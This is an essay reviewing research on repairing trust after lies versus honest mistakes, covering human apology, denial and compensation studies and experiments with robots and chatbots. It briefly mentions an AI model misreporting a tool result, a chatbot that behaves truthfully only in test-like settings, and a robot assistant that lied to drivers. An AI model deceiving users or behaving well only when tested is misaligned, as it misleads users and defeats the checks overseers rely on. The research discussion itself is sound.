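These results don't contradict the diagnosticity account. Siegel and colleagues made the two characters' choices equally informative, so that an ideal Bayesian learner would learn about both equally well. In the worked example, trust recovers slowly only because a lie is more informative than a true statement. Todorov (2018), in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, combines the two findings: one immoral act is often enough for people to condemn someone, but they are less certain of that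 judgment than of a favourable one. If people are also less certain after a lie, they may recover trust faster than the example suggests.

It is unclear whether these findings apply to lies, because nobody in the experiments lied to the participants, who were watching harm to someone else. Siegel and colleagues also caution that accepting money for painful but harmless shocks is a fairly mild wrong, and that more serious wrongs may have different effects. People do seem to be reliably more uncertain about those who behave badly, though the size of the gap varies. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* found the gap among incarcerated men, but it was smaller among those who had been exposed to more violence. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* also found it, but it was much smaller in people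 with the disorder.

### Some people think character can change

The worked example also assumes that an assistant is permanently honest or dishonest. People disagree about whether moral character is fixed in this way. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, found that people who believe it can change were more likely than those who believe it is fixed to trust a partner again after an apology and good behaviour. A simple message could induce either belief.

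This belief should speed up recovery, because the old lie gradually becomes less relevant if the liar may have reformed. Suppose the manager thinks a dishonest assistant has a 2 per cent chance of becoming honest before each new statement, and that honest assistants stay honest. The manager then needs 43 true statements, instead of 78, to regain 90 per cent confidence.

Believing that people can change can also count against a deceiver. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer, Kray and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception*, studied negotiators who learned that the other side had deceived them. Those who thought negotiating ability could change lowered their opinion of the deceiver's integrity, while those who thought that ability was fixed kept their first impression and did not see the deception as an ethical violation.

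The two studies concern different beliefs, one about moral character and the other about negotiating ability. The 2017 study measured the initial loss of trust, and the 2010 study measured its return. Both results may occur because people who see others as fixed are slow to revise any first impression. They would then keep a good opinion after discovering a lie, and a bad one after an apology.

Many people also expect some deception in negotiations. *Beyond Belief* cites a study in which 28 per cent of negotiators misrepresented their preferences to get a better deal. If fairly honest people lie in negotiations, such a lie is weaker evidence of bad character than a similar lie from a colleague reporting sales.

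### Should the same reasoning apply to software?

All of these experiments concern judgments of people or human institutions, so it is debatable whether the reasoning should extend to software that can be retrained. A person who lied last month usually has much the same character today, but a developer can retrain a chatbot to change how it behaves for every user. If retraining removed whatever caused the lie, the lie would be weak evidence about the new version.

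It is hard for a user to know whether retraining has made a dishonest chatbot honest. Suppose a user's belief that a chatbot is honest has fallen to 15 per cent, as in the worked example, and the developer then retrains it. If the user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that retraining would have made the chatbot honest if it was dishonest before, their belief should rise to about 58 per cent. To return to 90 per cent at once, the user would need to put that chance at about 88 per cent. That would take good evidence, such as independent tests. The developer's word may not be enough if the developer was responsible for the lie.

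Retraining might teach a chatbot to be truthful only in situations that resemble a test. A dishonest chatbot would then be at least as likely to pass the tests as an honest one, so a pass should not change the user's mind.

Retraining also makes a good record weaker evidence of future honesty. If an update can remove a tendency to lie, it can also introduce one, so a user who forgives a chatbot because it has changed should also be less confident in an honest chatbot after its next update.

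## What repairs trust between people after dishonesty?

Someone who wants to regain trust after a lie has to rely on words, payments and later conduct, because people, unlike AI systems, can't be retrained. In the best-known experiments on what to say, people accused of dishonesty regained more trust by denying it than by apologising. That result holds only when there is doubt about whether they did it. When there is proof, admitting the dishonesty works better than denying it, but does little to restore belief in the person's honesty.

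### Apology and denial when guilt is uncertain

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments with the job candidate described earlier. In the first, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a videotaped interview with one applicant. The recruiter mentioned that references at the applicant's last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Half the participants heard that she had not known the tax code well enough, and half heard that she had done it on purpose. She either took responsibility and apologised, saying it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. The recruiter had only hearsay, so participants could not tell whether the charge was true.

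In the second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews. Before rating the applicant, they read a ruling by the state accountancy board, which had investigated and found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows participants' average ratings, out of 7, of her integrity and of how likely they were to hire her. The "no ruling" rows come from the first experiment.

| Accusation | Ruling | Integrity: apology | Integrity: denial | Hiring: apology | Hiring: denial |
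|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | No ruling | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Incompetence | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Incompetence | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty | No ruling | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Dishonesty | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Dishonesty | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When no one had ruled on whether the accused person was guilty, an apology worked better than a denial after an accusation of incompetence, and a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. Someone who apologizes admits guilt but also signals that they will do better. On the schema account from the previous section, guilt is weak evidence about a person's skill but strong evidence about their honesty, so admitting it does more harm when the accusation is dishonesty.

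A separate group of 71 students rated the applicant just before the accusation and again just after it, before she replied. The accusation of dishonesty lowered her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14 and her hiring rating from 4.84 to 2.00. A denial restored most of what she had lost. An apology restored about half of the lost willingness to hire her, but left her integrity rating not far above 2.14. These comparisons are rough because different people rated her after she replied.

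Earlier studies of politicians had found similar results. In a 1988 experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, participants watched a simulated debate in which one candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate got more votes after denying the accusation than after apologizing.

### Shifting the blame, or refusing to comment

An apology can accept the blame or put it elsewhere. An accountant might say "I'm sorry, I should have known better" or "I'm sorry, my boss told me to do it". Kim and three colleagues compared these two kinds of apology in a 2006 follow-up, *When more blame is better than less*. According to Gao and Yan's summary in *Verbal or Written?* (2022), accepting the blame worked better after a failure of competence, while blaming outside circumstances worked better after a breach of integrity. This fits the first experiment, because an outside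 cause makes the act weaker evidence about the person's character.

Gao and Yan also tested the form of the apology, first with 499 students in eastern China who read a version of the tax story. They found that a written apology worked better after a breach of integrity and a spoken one after a failure of competence. But the students in that first experiment only read about the spoken apology, and every group got an apology, so it is hard to say how much trust either form restored.

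Lawyers often advise people accused of wrongdoing to say nothing. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested what this does to trust. In their first experiment, with 102 graduate business students, the tax accountant could also refuse to say whether the charge was true, saying the details should stay between her and her old firm. After an accusation of dishonesty, her integrity rating was 4.41 if she denied it, 3.57 if she refused to comment and 2.22 if she apologised. But participants were only slightly more willing to hire her after a refusal (3.29) than after an apology (3.06), and much more willing after a denial (4.29). After an accusation of incompetence, refusing to comment did about as badly as denial.

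The second experiment is more relevant here because it concerned a lie told to the people whose trust was at stake. The participants, 241 students in Singapore, watched news reports about a chief executive who asked employees to take a 10 per cent pay cut and promised to give up stock worth about 10 per cent of his own pay. The participants then read that, according to anonymous sources, he had received all the stock because his contract made it impossible to cancel. In one version he had not known this when he made the promise, and in the other he had, which would make the promise a lie.

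When an executive was accused of lying, denial still worked better than apology, but by much less than in the job interview. The executive's integrity rating was 2.81 after a denial, 2.49 after a refusal to comment and 2.27 after an apology, and the difference between denial and refusal was not statistically significant. The two experiments differed in country, story and type of accusation, so it is unclear why the advantage was smaller. The large effect in the job interview may not apply to every accusation of lying.

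Participants tended to see the executive's refusal to comment as fairly legitimate, but it did little to restore their trust in him. Ferrin and colleagues explain this with work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people believe a claim when they first take it in and reject it only later, if they have a reason to and enough attention to do so. A refusal to comment gives them no such reason, so they go on believing the accusation.

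### Why denial stops working

The comparison between apology and denial is uneven when guilt is uncertain. Participants who heard the accountant apologise for deliberately filing a false return knew that she had done it, while some of those who heard her deny it presumably believed she was innocent. The higher ratings after a denial therefore show the value of persuading people that one is innocent, but not that people trust someone they know to be dishonest.

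The board's ruling removed this doubt. When the board found the applicant guilty of dishonesty, her integrity rating was about the same whether she had denied it or apologised, but participants were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it (2.82, compared with 4.07 if she had apologised). Kim and colleagues report that denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty even when participants knew the truth, but this result averages over guilty and innocent applicants. Their table shows that almost all of the advantage came from the innocent ones.

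A guilty person's denial is a second lie, yet it didn't lower the integrity rating further. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise false denials so little, but participants who learned that she had filed a false return on purpose probably already thought her dishonest. With the invented numbers from the previous section, one lie cuts the manager's confidence in an assistant's honesty from 90 to 15 per cent. A second, equally informative lie would cut it to less than 1 per cent, which is a much smaller drop because so little confidence was left.

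The incompetence rows are more useful for comparing a lie with a mistake. When the board found the applicant guilty, her integrity rating was 4.60 if she had admitted not knowing the tax code and 2.62 if she had denied it, which was as low as if she had filed the false return deliberately. Lying about the mistake lowered her rating by two points out of seven for integrity and by more than one point for hiring. One flaw is that the board cited "evidence of malfeasance", which suggests deliberate wrongdoing, even when the charge was ignorance. Both groups read those words, but they may have hurt the applicant more when she had also denied the charge.

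The hiring figures also show why a guilty person might be tempted to deny. If nobody ever proves the charge of dishonesty, a denial gives a rating 0.88 points higher than an apology. If someone does prove it, a denial gives a rating 1.25 points lower. With a chance p of exposure, the average advantage of denial is

0.88(1 − p) − 1.25p

which is positive as long as p is below about 41 per cent. This combines two experiments with different participants and ignores everything that happens after the hiring decision, so the threshold is only illustrative. For a lie that has already come to light, p is 1 and denial clearly loses.

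### When the evidence is strong but not conclusive

Accusations often come with evidence that falls short of proof. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, studied such accusations by having 282 students in Sweden read newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company whose executives were suspected of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was still under way and the officials denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either apologised or dismissed the claims as groundless.

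With weak evidence, denial did better than apology on every measure. For example, the company's integrity rating was 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. With strong evidence, denial still scored higher on integrity (3.16 to 2.43), but participants were about equally willing to trust the company after either response. The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, since denial outperformed apology on only some measures of trust when the evidence was strong. Participants also didn't find the strong evidence conclusive. They rated its strength at 4.84 out of 7, and Fuoli and colleagues suggest that some of them still found the denial credible.

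They cite two older experiments. In one, from 1997, participants knew the accused person was guilty, and apology worked better than denial. In the other, from 1995, denial damaged a company's image when the evidence against it was irrefutable.

The same distinction may explain why research on corporate crises has mostly favoured apology. Fuoli and colleagues point out that many of these studies used plane crashes or product recalls, where the company could hardly deny the event and the cause was usually an accident. Other results are harder to turn into advice. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six approaches and found that apology and denial were the two most effective with customers. A meta-analysis, *Repairing an organization's image in times of crises*, describes when to use each strategy as a fundamental question that is still open.

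The way someone denies a charge also affects trust. Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson (2019), in *Denial and Empathy*, asked 240 students to imagine confronting a boss whose dishonesty had lost them a promotion or lost everyone their bonuses. The boss's reply either showed understanding of their anger or didn't. Empathy improved trust overall, and a denial with empathy led to markedly higher ratings of the boss's integrity. Participants gave their ratings straight after the reply, with no later ruling to contradict it. This is a little worrying, because a guilty boss could show the same empathy as an innocent one.

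### Admission and explanation

Once people have proof of a lie, the liar usually does better to admit it. Participants who knew that the accountant had been dishonest were more willing to hire her if she had apologised, although they thought no better of her integrity. This suggests that they gave her some credit for admitting what she had done, or thought her less likely to do it again.

But the accountant apologised before the board had ruled. A liar who confesses only after others have found proof gives up much less, and people may give less credit for it. Kim and colleagues did not test such a late apology, and the ineffective apology in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game did not mention the lies.

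*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* compared an apology with an excuse and with a refusal, in an experiment with 368 participants about an organisation's ethical failure. The apology helped to restore trust because people found it more credible, but it also had a disadvantage that reduced trust. It is therefore hard to predict whether even a believable apology will help overall.

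Explanations have broader support. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explaining a decision strongly affected how fair people thought it was and how they responded. Excuses, which admit that something bad happened but blame circumstances, worked better than justifications, which defend it as right. The effects were stronger after unfavourable outcomes.

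The meta-analysis was not about lies, and a liar's explanation, unlike most others, comes from someone whose word is now in doubt. Suppose the assistant in the sales example admits to inflating the figure and says that a senior colleague ordered it. The manager has little reason to believe the claim about the colleague unless an email or a witness confirms it. If the explanation turns out to be false, the assistant has lied again. An admission can still be useful without restoring trust, because the manager may learn from it which other figures to throw out.

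### Paying the money back

Compensation restores trust well after incompetence but seems to do very little after dishonesty. The evidence comes from two experiments in *Is Trust for Sale?*. In the first, 141 Americans read about a person who had caused someone else to lose $100, either through lack of skill or through insincerity. The person then paid back nothing, $100 or $150. When the cause was lack of skill, average trust rose from 2.95 out of 7 with no payment to 5.03 with full repayment. When the cause was insincerity, it rose only from 1.37 to 1.93, a change that was not statistically significant. The extra $50 made no significant difference in either case.

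The second, the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, included an actual lie. Each participant watched someone they believed to be another student, Player A, solve puzzles for money. Player A first earned money for themselves and then for Player B. In one version, Player A solved few puzzles in both rounds. In the other, Player A solved every puzzle in the first round but only a few in the second. In both versions, Player A told Player B that the poor result was down to "poor skill at this type of task", which was true in the first version and a lie in the second.

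The results of both rounds then exposed the lie. Player B ended up with €3 less than if Player A had performed as well for them as they had for Player A. Player A paid nothing, €3 or €9 in compensation. Finally, participants chose which of the two they wanted as a partner for an unrelated task that needed no mathematics.

Paying €3 made the odds of choosing Player A about five times as high as paying nothing when Player A had told the truth, but it made no difference when Player A had lied. After a lie, even paying €9 made almost no difference. The gap between the truthful and dishonest versions was statistically significant for the €9 payment but not quite for the €3 payment.

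This is one of the few experiments to compare an exposed lie with an honest failure that cost the victim the same amount. It doesn't isolate the effect of the lie, because the dishonest player had also made less effort for someone else than for themselves. Participants were onlookers who had neither lost money nor believed the lie, and a victim might value repayment more. Player A also paid without admitting the lie, so the experiment doesn't show whether money would help if it came with a confession.

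### Penance and new leadership

Penance is a sacrifice made to show regret. Anyone can apologise, so an apology alone is weak evidence that the person has changed. An apology that comes with a sacrifice is more convincing, because someone who felt no regret would be less willing to make it. *When talk is not cheap* (Bottom and colleagues, 2002), the classic study, examined how players rebuild cooperation in repeated games after one has exploited the other. Later researchers cite it as evidence that substantive amends can restore trust. Kim and colleagues report that it also found admitting the act worked better than denying it after a short interaction, but denying it could work better after a longer one. The breach in these games was exploitation, though, which doesn't necessarily involve lying.

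In *Heads will roll!*, Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues (2018) tested penance and dismissal in the same study, using the story of the chief executive who kept his stock. All 87 participants, again students in Singapore, read that he had obscured the truth to protect his own interests. In one group, the board said only that it hoped the company could move forward. In another, the board made him resign. In the third, it made him apologise, took back the stock and cut his salary, so that he lost 20 per cent of his annual pay, twice what he had promised to give up.

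Both actions raised trust in the company, by 1.34 points on a seven-point scale for the dismissal and 1.42 for the apology and penance. The executive's integrity rating was only 0.52 points higher after the dismissal and 0.36 points higher after the penance, and the second difference was not statistically significant. Participants saw him as more repentant after the dismissal, perhaps because he had been punished, although the researchers had expected it to make him look worse.

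A company can thus recover a good deal of trust by acting against the person who lied, an option the liar doesn't have. It is less clear which part of the penance worked, since it combined an apology, a financial penalty and the board's assurance that nothing similar would happen again. The board also forced the penance on the executive. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that voluntary efforts restore trust by persuading the victim that whatever caused the violation is unlikely to recur. If so, a penalty imposed by others may be better evidence of the company's standards than of the executive's.

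### Outside checks and an honest record

An outside body can sometimes restore trust when the accused person's word is not enough. When the accountancy board cleared the applicant of dishonesty, her integrity rating after a denial was 5.30, compared with 4.39 when participants had only her word. This helps only people who are innocent, and these experiments don't test whether continuing outside checks, such as audits, restore trust in someone who has been caught lying. A 2014 study by Gillespie and colleagues, cited by Fuoli and colleagues, followed a single organisation over time after a breach of trust and concluded that openness and cooperation helped it regain trust in the long run. Without a comparison case, it is hard to know how much of the recovery came from the openness.

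Checks can make it safe to rely on a known liar even if trust never returns. A manager who verifies every sales figure doesn't need to believe the assistant who reports them. But, as the previous section explained, honesty when inspection is certain is no evidence of an honest character. Checking a random sample, without telling the assistant which figures are in it, might be a better compromise. The manager would catch some lies, and a run of accurate figures would still be some evidence of honesty, because a dishonest assistant would sometimes risk lying.

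Behaving honestly afterward has more direct evidence behind it than any other remedy for a proven lie. In the trust game by Schweitzer and colleagues, most of the recovery in trust after two lies came from seeing the partner return the money, and a new promise added little.

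## Does dishonesty by a machine damage trust more than a malfunction does?

Experiments with robots suggest that people distinguish a machine that fails from one that acts against them, but their results differ on which loses more trust. The answer seems to depend largely on how clearly people can see what the machine did, and on whether researchers measure ratings, feelings or money. The experiments also barely tested lying. Most of the machines took points or money for themselves, or put someone in danger to save time, and the closest any came to lying was breaking a promise.

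### Two robots that cost the team the same

A fair comparison needs a malfunction and an act of misconduct that do equal harm. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes a search game that Zahra Rezaei Khavas and colleagues built for this purpose. A person and a robot look for hidden targets over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score. A red circle takes 100 points from the team and benefits nobody, so a robot that collects red circles is bad at the task. A pink triangle also takes 100 points from the team but adds 100 to the finder's own score, so a robot that collects pink triangles is helping itself at the team's expense.

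Participants can't watch the robot search. At the end of each round, they must decide whether to add its score to the team's or discard it. They see which targets it collected only after they decide, so they have to guess what it just did from what it did in earlier rounds. After the tenth round, they also fill in a trust questionnaire.

Someone who cared only about the team's score would treat the two robots alike, because the team loses 100 points on each target either way. If its own score is also counted, the selfish robot does less harm, because it moves points from the team to itself while the inept robot destroys them. If people trust the selfish robot less, it must be because of what they infer about it from its choices.

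Rezaei Khavas and colleagues concluded that the selfish robot lost more trust. The online version had around 100 participants, each paid $4. Trivedi and colleagues describe the result as preliminary. They report that people reacted differently to the two robots and that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust, but they give no averages or effect sizes. Their account is therefore evidence that the reason for the loss matters, but it gives little indication of how much.

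Participants in the online game also had to remember what each symbol was worth. For a planned follow-up in a simulated office, Trivedi and colleagues replaced the symbols with a fire extinguisher, a fire and a "life potion", which are easier to tell apart. They also proposed a later version in which the robot could chat with participants and misguide them, which would be much closer to a test of lying.

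### A game in which incompetence did more damage

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory got nearly the opposite result from a different game in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022). Participants played a "banker" with $50 of real money. In each of five rounds, they lent between $1 and $13 to a "runner", who used it to earn more by collecting boxes in a virtual maze. Before each loan, the runner announced how much it would pay back. The runner was either a person the participant had met at the start or a small humanoid robot called NAO. In fact, both followed the same pre-recorded script.

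The runner behaved well at first and then let the banker down in rounds three and four, in one of three ways:

- In the ability version, it ran into buildings and wandered off to places with no boxes.
- In the integrity version, it collected boxes as well as before but paid back less than it had promised.
- In the benevolence version, it went mainly for red boxes, whose earnings only the runner could keep.

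The banker got the same amount back each time, so only the reason for the loss differed. In round five the runner behaved well again.

Ratings of the runner's ability fell most after poor running, but ratings of its benevolence and integrity fell by about the same amount in all three versions. Participants judged a runner that had crashed into buildings to be about as unprincipled as one that had broken its word. Loans also fell by similar amounts. But the study had only 44 participants, or about seven for each combination of partner and violation. Alarcon and colleagues themselves call it underpowered, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

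*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) is the final report on a larger set of four studies that used the same game, with 204 participants in person and 953 online. One of the online studies used only partners that participants believed were human. Incompetence did the most damage on every measure, including the money that participants were willing to risk. Selfish box-collecting and broken promises did less damage, and their effects did not differ noticeably from each other.

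Since that study involved no robots, the result cannot come from any special attitude to machines. It also conflicts with most research on people, which suggests that a broken promise should do more damage than incompetence. The most likely explanation is the design of the game. Bankers could watch the runner make mistakes in the maze, so its incompetence was obvious. When it broke a promise, they saw only a disappointing payment. They never learned how much the runner had earned, and they knew it could secretly switch to a riskier investment after taking the loan, so a low payment might have been due to theft, a bad gamble or bad luck.

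In the search game, by contrast, participants saw exactly which targets the robot had taken, so it was hard to excuse the robot for taking many pink triangles. This difference may explain much of the conflict between the two games' results, and it fits the earlier point that a lie does little damage if it could pass for a mistake. When a chatbot gives a false answer, the user can usually see that something is wrong but not why, as when the runner pays back too little.

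### The same offence by a person and by a robot

Two theories disagree about whether people respond to machines as they do to other people. The "computers are social actors" theory holds that people apply social habits to machines without thinking about it. They might be polite to a computer, for example, while insisting that it has no feelings. If this theory is right, a robot that breaks a promise should lose about as much trust as a person who does. The unique-agent hypothesis holds that people have separate expectations of machines, including almost perfect performance, and are therefore less forgiving when one fails.

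The evidence on feelings supports the second theory. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) compared people's emotional reactions to a human and a robot partner. An ability violation reduced positive feelings more when the robot committed it, whereas integrity and benevolence violations reduced them more when the human did. People also had more negative feelings overall with a human partner, which suggests that being let down by a person feels worse.

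But in the same study, ability violations affected negative feelings more than integrity violations did, so it does not support the idea that misconduct always upsets people more than failure. An earlier experiment by Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues, with 97 participants and a similar investment game, found no difference in feelings between human and robot partners. It compared trustworthy and untrustworthy behaviour in general, so it could not have detected opposite reactions to different kinds of violation.

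Ratings of trustworthiness are less consistent. In the laboratory study that Alarcon describes, the robot's ratings fell more than the human's after both incompetence and selfish box-collecting. In the online study that followed, the human's overall rating fell more than the robot's. Broken promises had a more consistent effect. In both studies, and in an earlier one with almost the same violation, a robot that paid back less than it had promised lost about as much trust as a person who did the same.

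This result is the most relevant to lying, and it favours the view that people judge a machine's broken promise much as they judge a person's. Alarcon suggests instead that people use their assumptions about machines to interpret what they see, and that a low payment with no visible cause gave them too little to interpret. If participants had seen proof that the robot never meant to pay, they might have treated it differently from a person.

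In decisions about money, people have mostly treated human and robot partners alike. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) found differences between the two in all three ratings of trustworthiness, a marginal difference in people's willingness to trust, and no difference in their behaviour. In the small 2022 study, however, participants lent more to the robot than to the person after a violation. These studies come from one research group, and some belong to the same project, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

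### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

A machine can act against someone's interests without being selfish. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues studied a partner that put its teammate at risk to finish a mission on time. They argue that this is more realistic than a greedy robot, since robots don't have human motives such as greed.

The participants were 44 students, mostly Dutch, who carried out two reconnaissance missions in a video game. Half had a virtual soldier as their guide and half a virtual four-legged robot. The guide was supposed to steer them around hidden explosives, but partway through each mission one went off a few metres ahead, without doing any harm in the game. In one mission, the guide then said that it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said that it had chosen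 the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the participant to danger.

Participants rated the guide before the explosion, just after it, and after the explanation. They did not yet know the cause at the second rating, so any difference in how trust changed afterwards can be attributed to the explanation. The table shows average ratings out of 5, with human and robot guides combined.

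| Explanation | Rating | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistake | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After hearing that the guide had made a mistake, participants rated its benevolence and integrity almost as highly as they had at the start. If they heard instead that it had acted by choice, their rating of its integrity did not improve and their rating of its benevolence fell further. Ratings of its ability recovered partly in both cases. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, which Kox and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the two may have seemed too similar, since both were virtual characters who gave spoken instructions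 and couldn't hear a reply.

The explanations also differed in more than intent. The guide that said "I failed to advise you correctly" accepted responsibility, and Kox and colleagues think this may have worked as an apology. The guide that made a choice admitted the danger but defended its decision. Some participants blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the sensor was part of a robot guide. A robot that blamed its own poor judgment might have regained less trust.

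The guide that chose the risky route truthfully admitted doing so. Participants' ratings of its integrity hardly changed after the admission, even though one of the statements they rated was "I would characterize my partner as honest". A low integrity score for a machine may therefore reflect a general dislike of how it treats people rather than a belief that it lies, so it is risky to treat findings about "moral trust" as findings about deception.

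Participants liked the guide less after the choice than after the mistake, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) was designed to measure behaviour more directly. In it, 75 people went through a virtual-reality maze with a drone that gave bad advice, either in error or by choice, but too few followed the advice for the researchers to run their planned analysis.

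### Are people harder on machines that fail?

The belief that machines should be nearly perfect could make an ordinary malfunction as damaging as a lie. Alarcon cites an experiment in which participants guessed the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an avatar or a person. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest when its advice became unreliable.

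The earlier worked example shows why this might happen. One error cut the manager's belief that the assistant was skilled from 90 to 64 per cent. If the manager expects a good machine to err in only 1 per cent of tasks, instead of 10, one error cuts that belief to about 15 per cent, as far as the lie did.

Trust would still recover much faster after the malfunction. Six correct results would bring the manager's belief in the machine's skill back to 90 per cent, whereas recovery from the lie took 78 true statements. This is because a bad machine that fails half the time would soon fail again, while an occasional liar could tell the truth many times before the next lie. If people reason like this, an experiment that measures trust right after the event could find a malfunction and a lie equally harmful, even though the lie would do far more damage over the following weeks.

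The robot studies can't answer this question because few of them track trust for long. In the laboratory money game, ratings rose after one honest round but stayed below their original level, and the game ended before participants could make another loan. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* followed a team over several missions. Unethical acts by an AI teammate affected nearly every measure of trust, but by the third mission trust in the AI had returned to its level in the first. Trust recovered faster than the worked example would suggest, though the acts were not necessarily lies and the study did not compare them with malfunctions.

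### Does a machine have to mean it?

Misconduct by a machine can damage trust more than a malfunction does only if people think the machine acted on purpose, or at least that its design made it put other goals first. Kox and colleagues describe research by Hidalgo and others which found that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. Participants in one such study blamed a human for pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley towards a smaller group of people, but blamed a robot for not pulling it.

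The search game and the military game both suggest that a lie and a malfunction can damage trust in a machine differently even when they cause the same loss, since people reacted to the reason for the loss. They may not have believed that the robot had intentions in the human sense. To lose trust in it, they only had to think that a robot programmed to put speed first would do so again.

Frazier, McCurry and colleagues found that people trusted a robot less when it broke social norms, and that their trust was correlated with how much agency (roughly, the capacity to act for itself) they thought it had. The correlation doesn't establish whether seeing agency in a robot makes people judge its misconduct more harshly. To test that, an experimenter would need to vary how much agency the robot seemed to have while keeping the offence the same.

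Some of the experiments also gave their robots motives that are hard to believe. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot keeping part of the profits may have confused participants, since it has no use for money. Participants who can't see why a robot would steal may see the theft as a malfunction rather than an integrity violation, or they may blame the robot's developer. If a commercial chatbot misled customers to sell them something, the motive would be much clearer, because the company would profit. The chatbot might therefore lose more trust than these robots did.

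### From selfish machines to lying ones

Unlike a robot that lies, a selfish robot that accurately reports what it has collected gives its teammate no reason to doubt its other reports. None of the selfish robots in the search game misreported what they had collected, because the game itself displayed their scores.

Broken promises come closer to dishonesty. The runner in the money game broke one, and so did the robot in *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), which broke a promise to a human player during a competitive game. The robot then presented the breach to the 82 participants as a failure of either competence or integrity. But the experiment was designed to compare apologies with denials, so it bears mainly on how a robot can regain trust. A robot's broken promise is also even more ambiguous than a person's, because a change of plan, a fault and a false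 promise can all look the same from outside.

*Scammed by Robots*, a study of robots that collude against a person, cites earlier findings that people took a robot's dishonesty as a sign that it was intelligent and capable. If a lie raises ratings of ability while lowering ratings of honesty, an overall trust score could understate the damage. A user might even rely more on such a robot for tasks in which it had nothing to gain by lying.

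A direct test could use the sales assistant described earlier. Every participant would receive the same false figure and lose the same amount by acting on it. Half would then learn that the assistant had misread a column, and half that it had lied. Within each half, some would be told that the assistant was a person and others that it was an AI system. The experimenters would then count how many of the assistant's next fifty figures each participant checked.

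The hard part would be convincing people that the AI had lied. A person can confess, or an email can show what they knew. With an AI system, even a log that contains the right figure may not be enough to convince them, as when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool result.

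## Can a robot or chatbot win back trust after it has lied?

A robot can win back some trust after a lie, but in the main experiment on this question, the most effective apology didn't admit the lie. People who heard it knew that the robot had given them false information, but not that it had done so on purpose. Researchers have studied robots' errors far more than their lies. Apologies and explanations often help after an error, though they seem to work less well once errors repeat. No experiment appears to have tested how a chatbot can regain trust after a proven lie.

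### A false warning about police

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested repair after an outright lie. Their 341 online and 20 in-person participants drove a simulated car with a robot assistant, and had to get a dying friend to hospital in time. As they set off, the assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. There were no police. Participants learned this on arrival, when the story had them ask the assistant why it had given them false information. It gave one of five replies:

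- It said it was sorry for deceiving them.
- It apologised for deceiving them in more emotional terms and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologised and explained that it had expected them to drive recklessly in their emotional state, and had thought that deceiving them was the best way to slow them down.
- It said only that it was sorry.
- It said only that they had arrived.

Participants rated their trust before the drive and again after the reply. No reply fully restored trust, but the bare "sorry" repaired it best. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that explained why the assistant had lied repaired trust best.

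The bare apology and the reply that only announced their arrival both left the lie unmentioned, but the apology did better. Keeping quiet about the lie was therefore not enough on its own, and the word "sorry" must have helped.

Comparing the bare apology with the short apology that admitted the deception is more revealing. Both groups heard the same false warning and took the same drive, but only the group that heard the admission learned that the robot had meant to deceive them, and their trust recovered less. This is close to a direct test of a lie against a malfunction, which the selfish-robot experiments lacked, but nobody told the bare-apology group that a sensor had failed. Some of them may have suspected a lie anyway, in which case the real gap between a lie and a known malfunction would be larger.

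Participants gave their ratings right after the reply and had no second drive in which to act on them. Those who learned of the lie heard about it from the robot. A user who finds out from a log or a news report might react more harshly, since the robot would get no credit for admitting it. The robot also lied to protect the driver, so the results may not apply to a lie that served the robot's maker. Twenty people are too few to compare five replies, so the ranking depends on the online sample.

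### Why the vague apology worked

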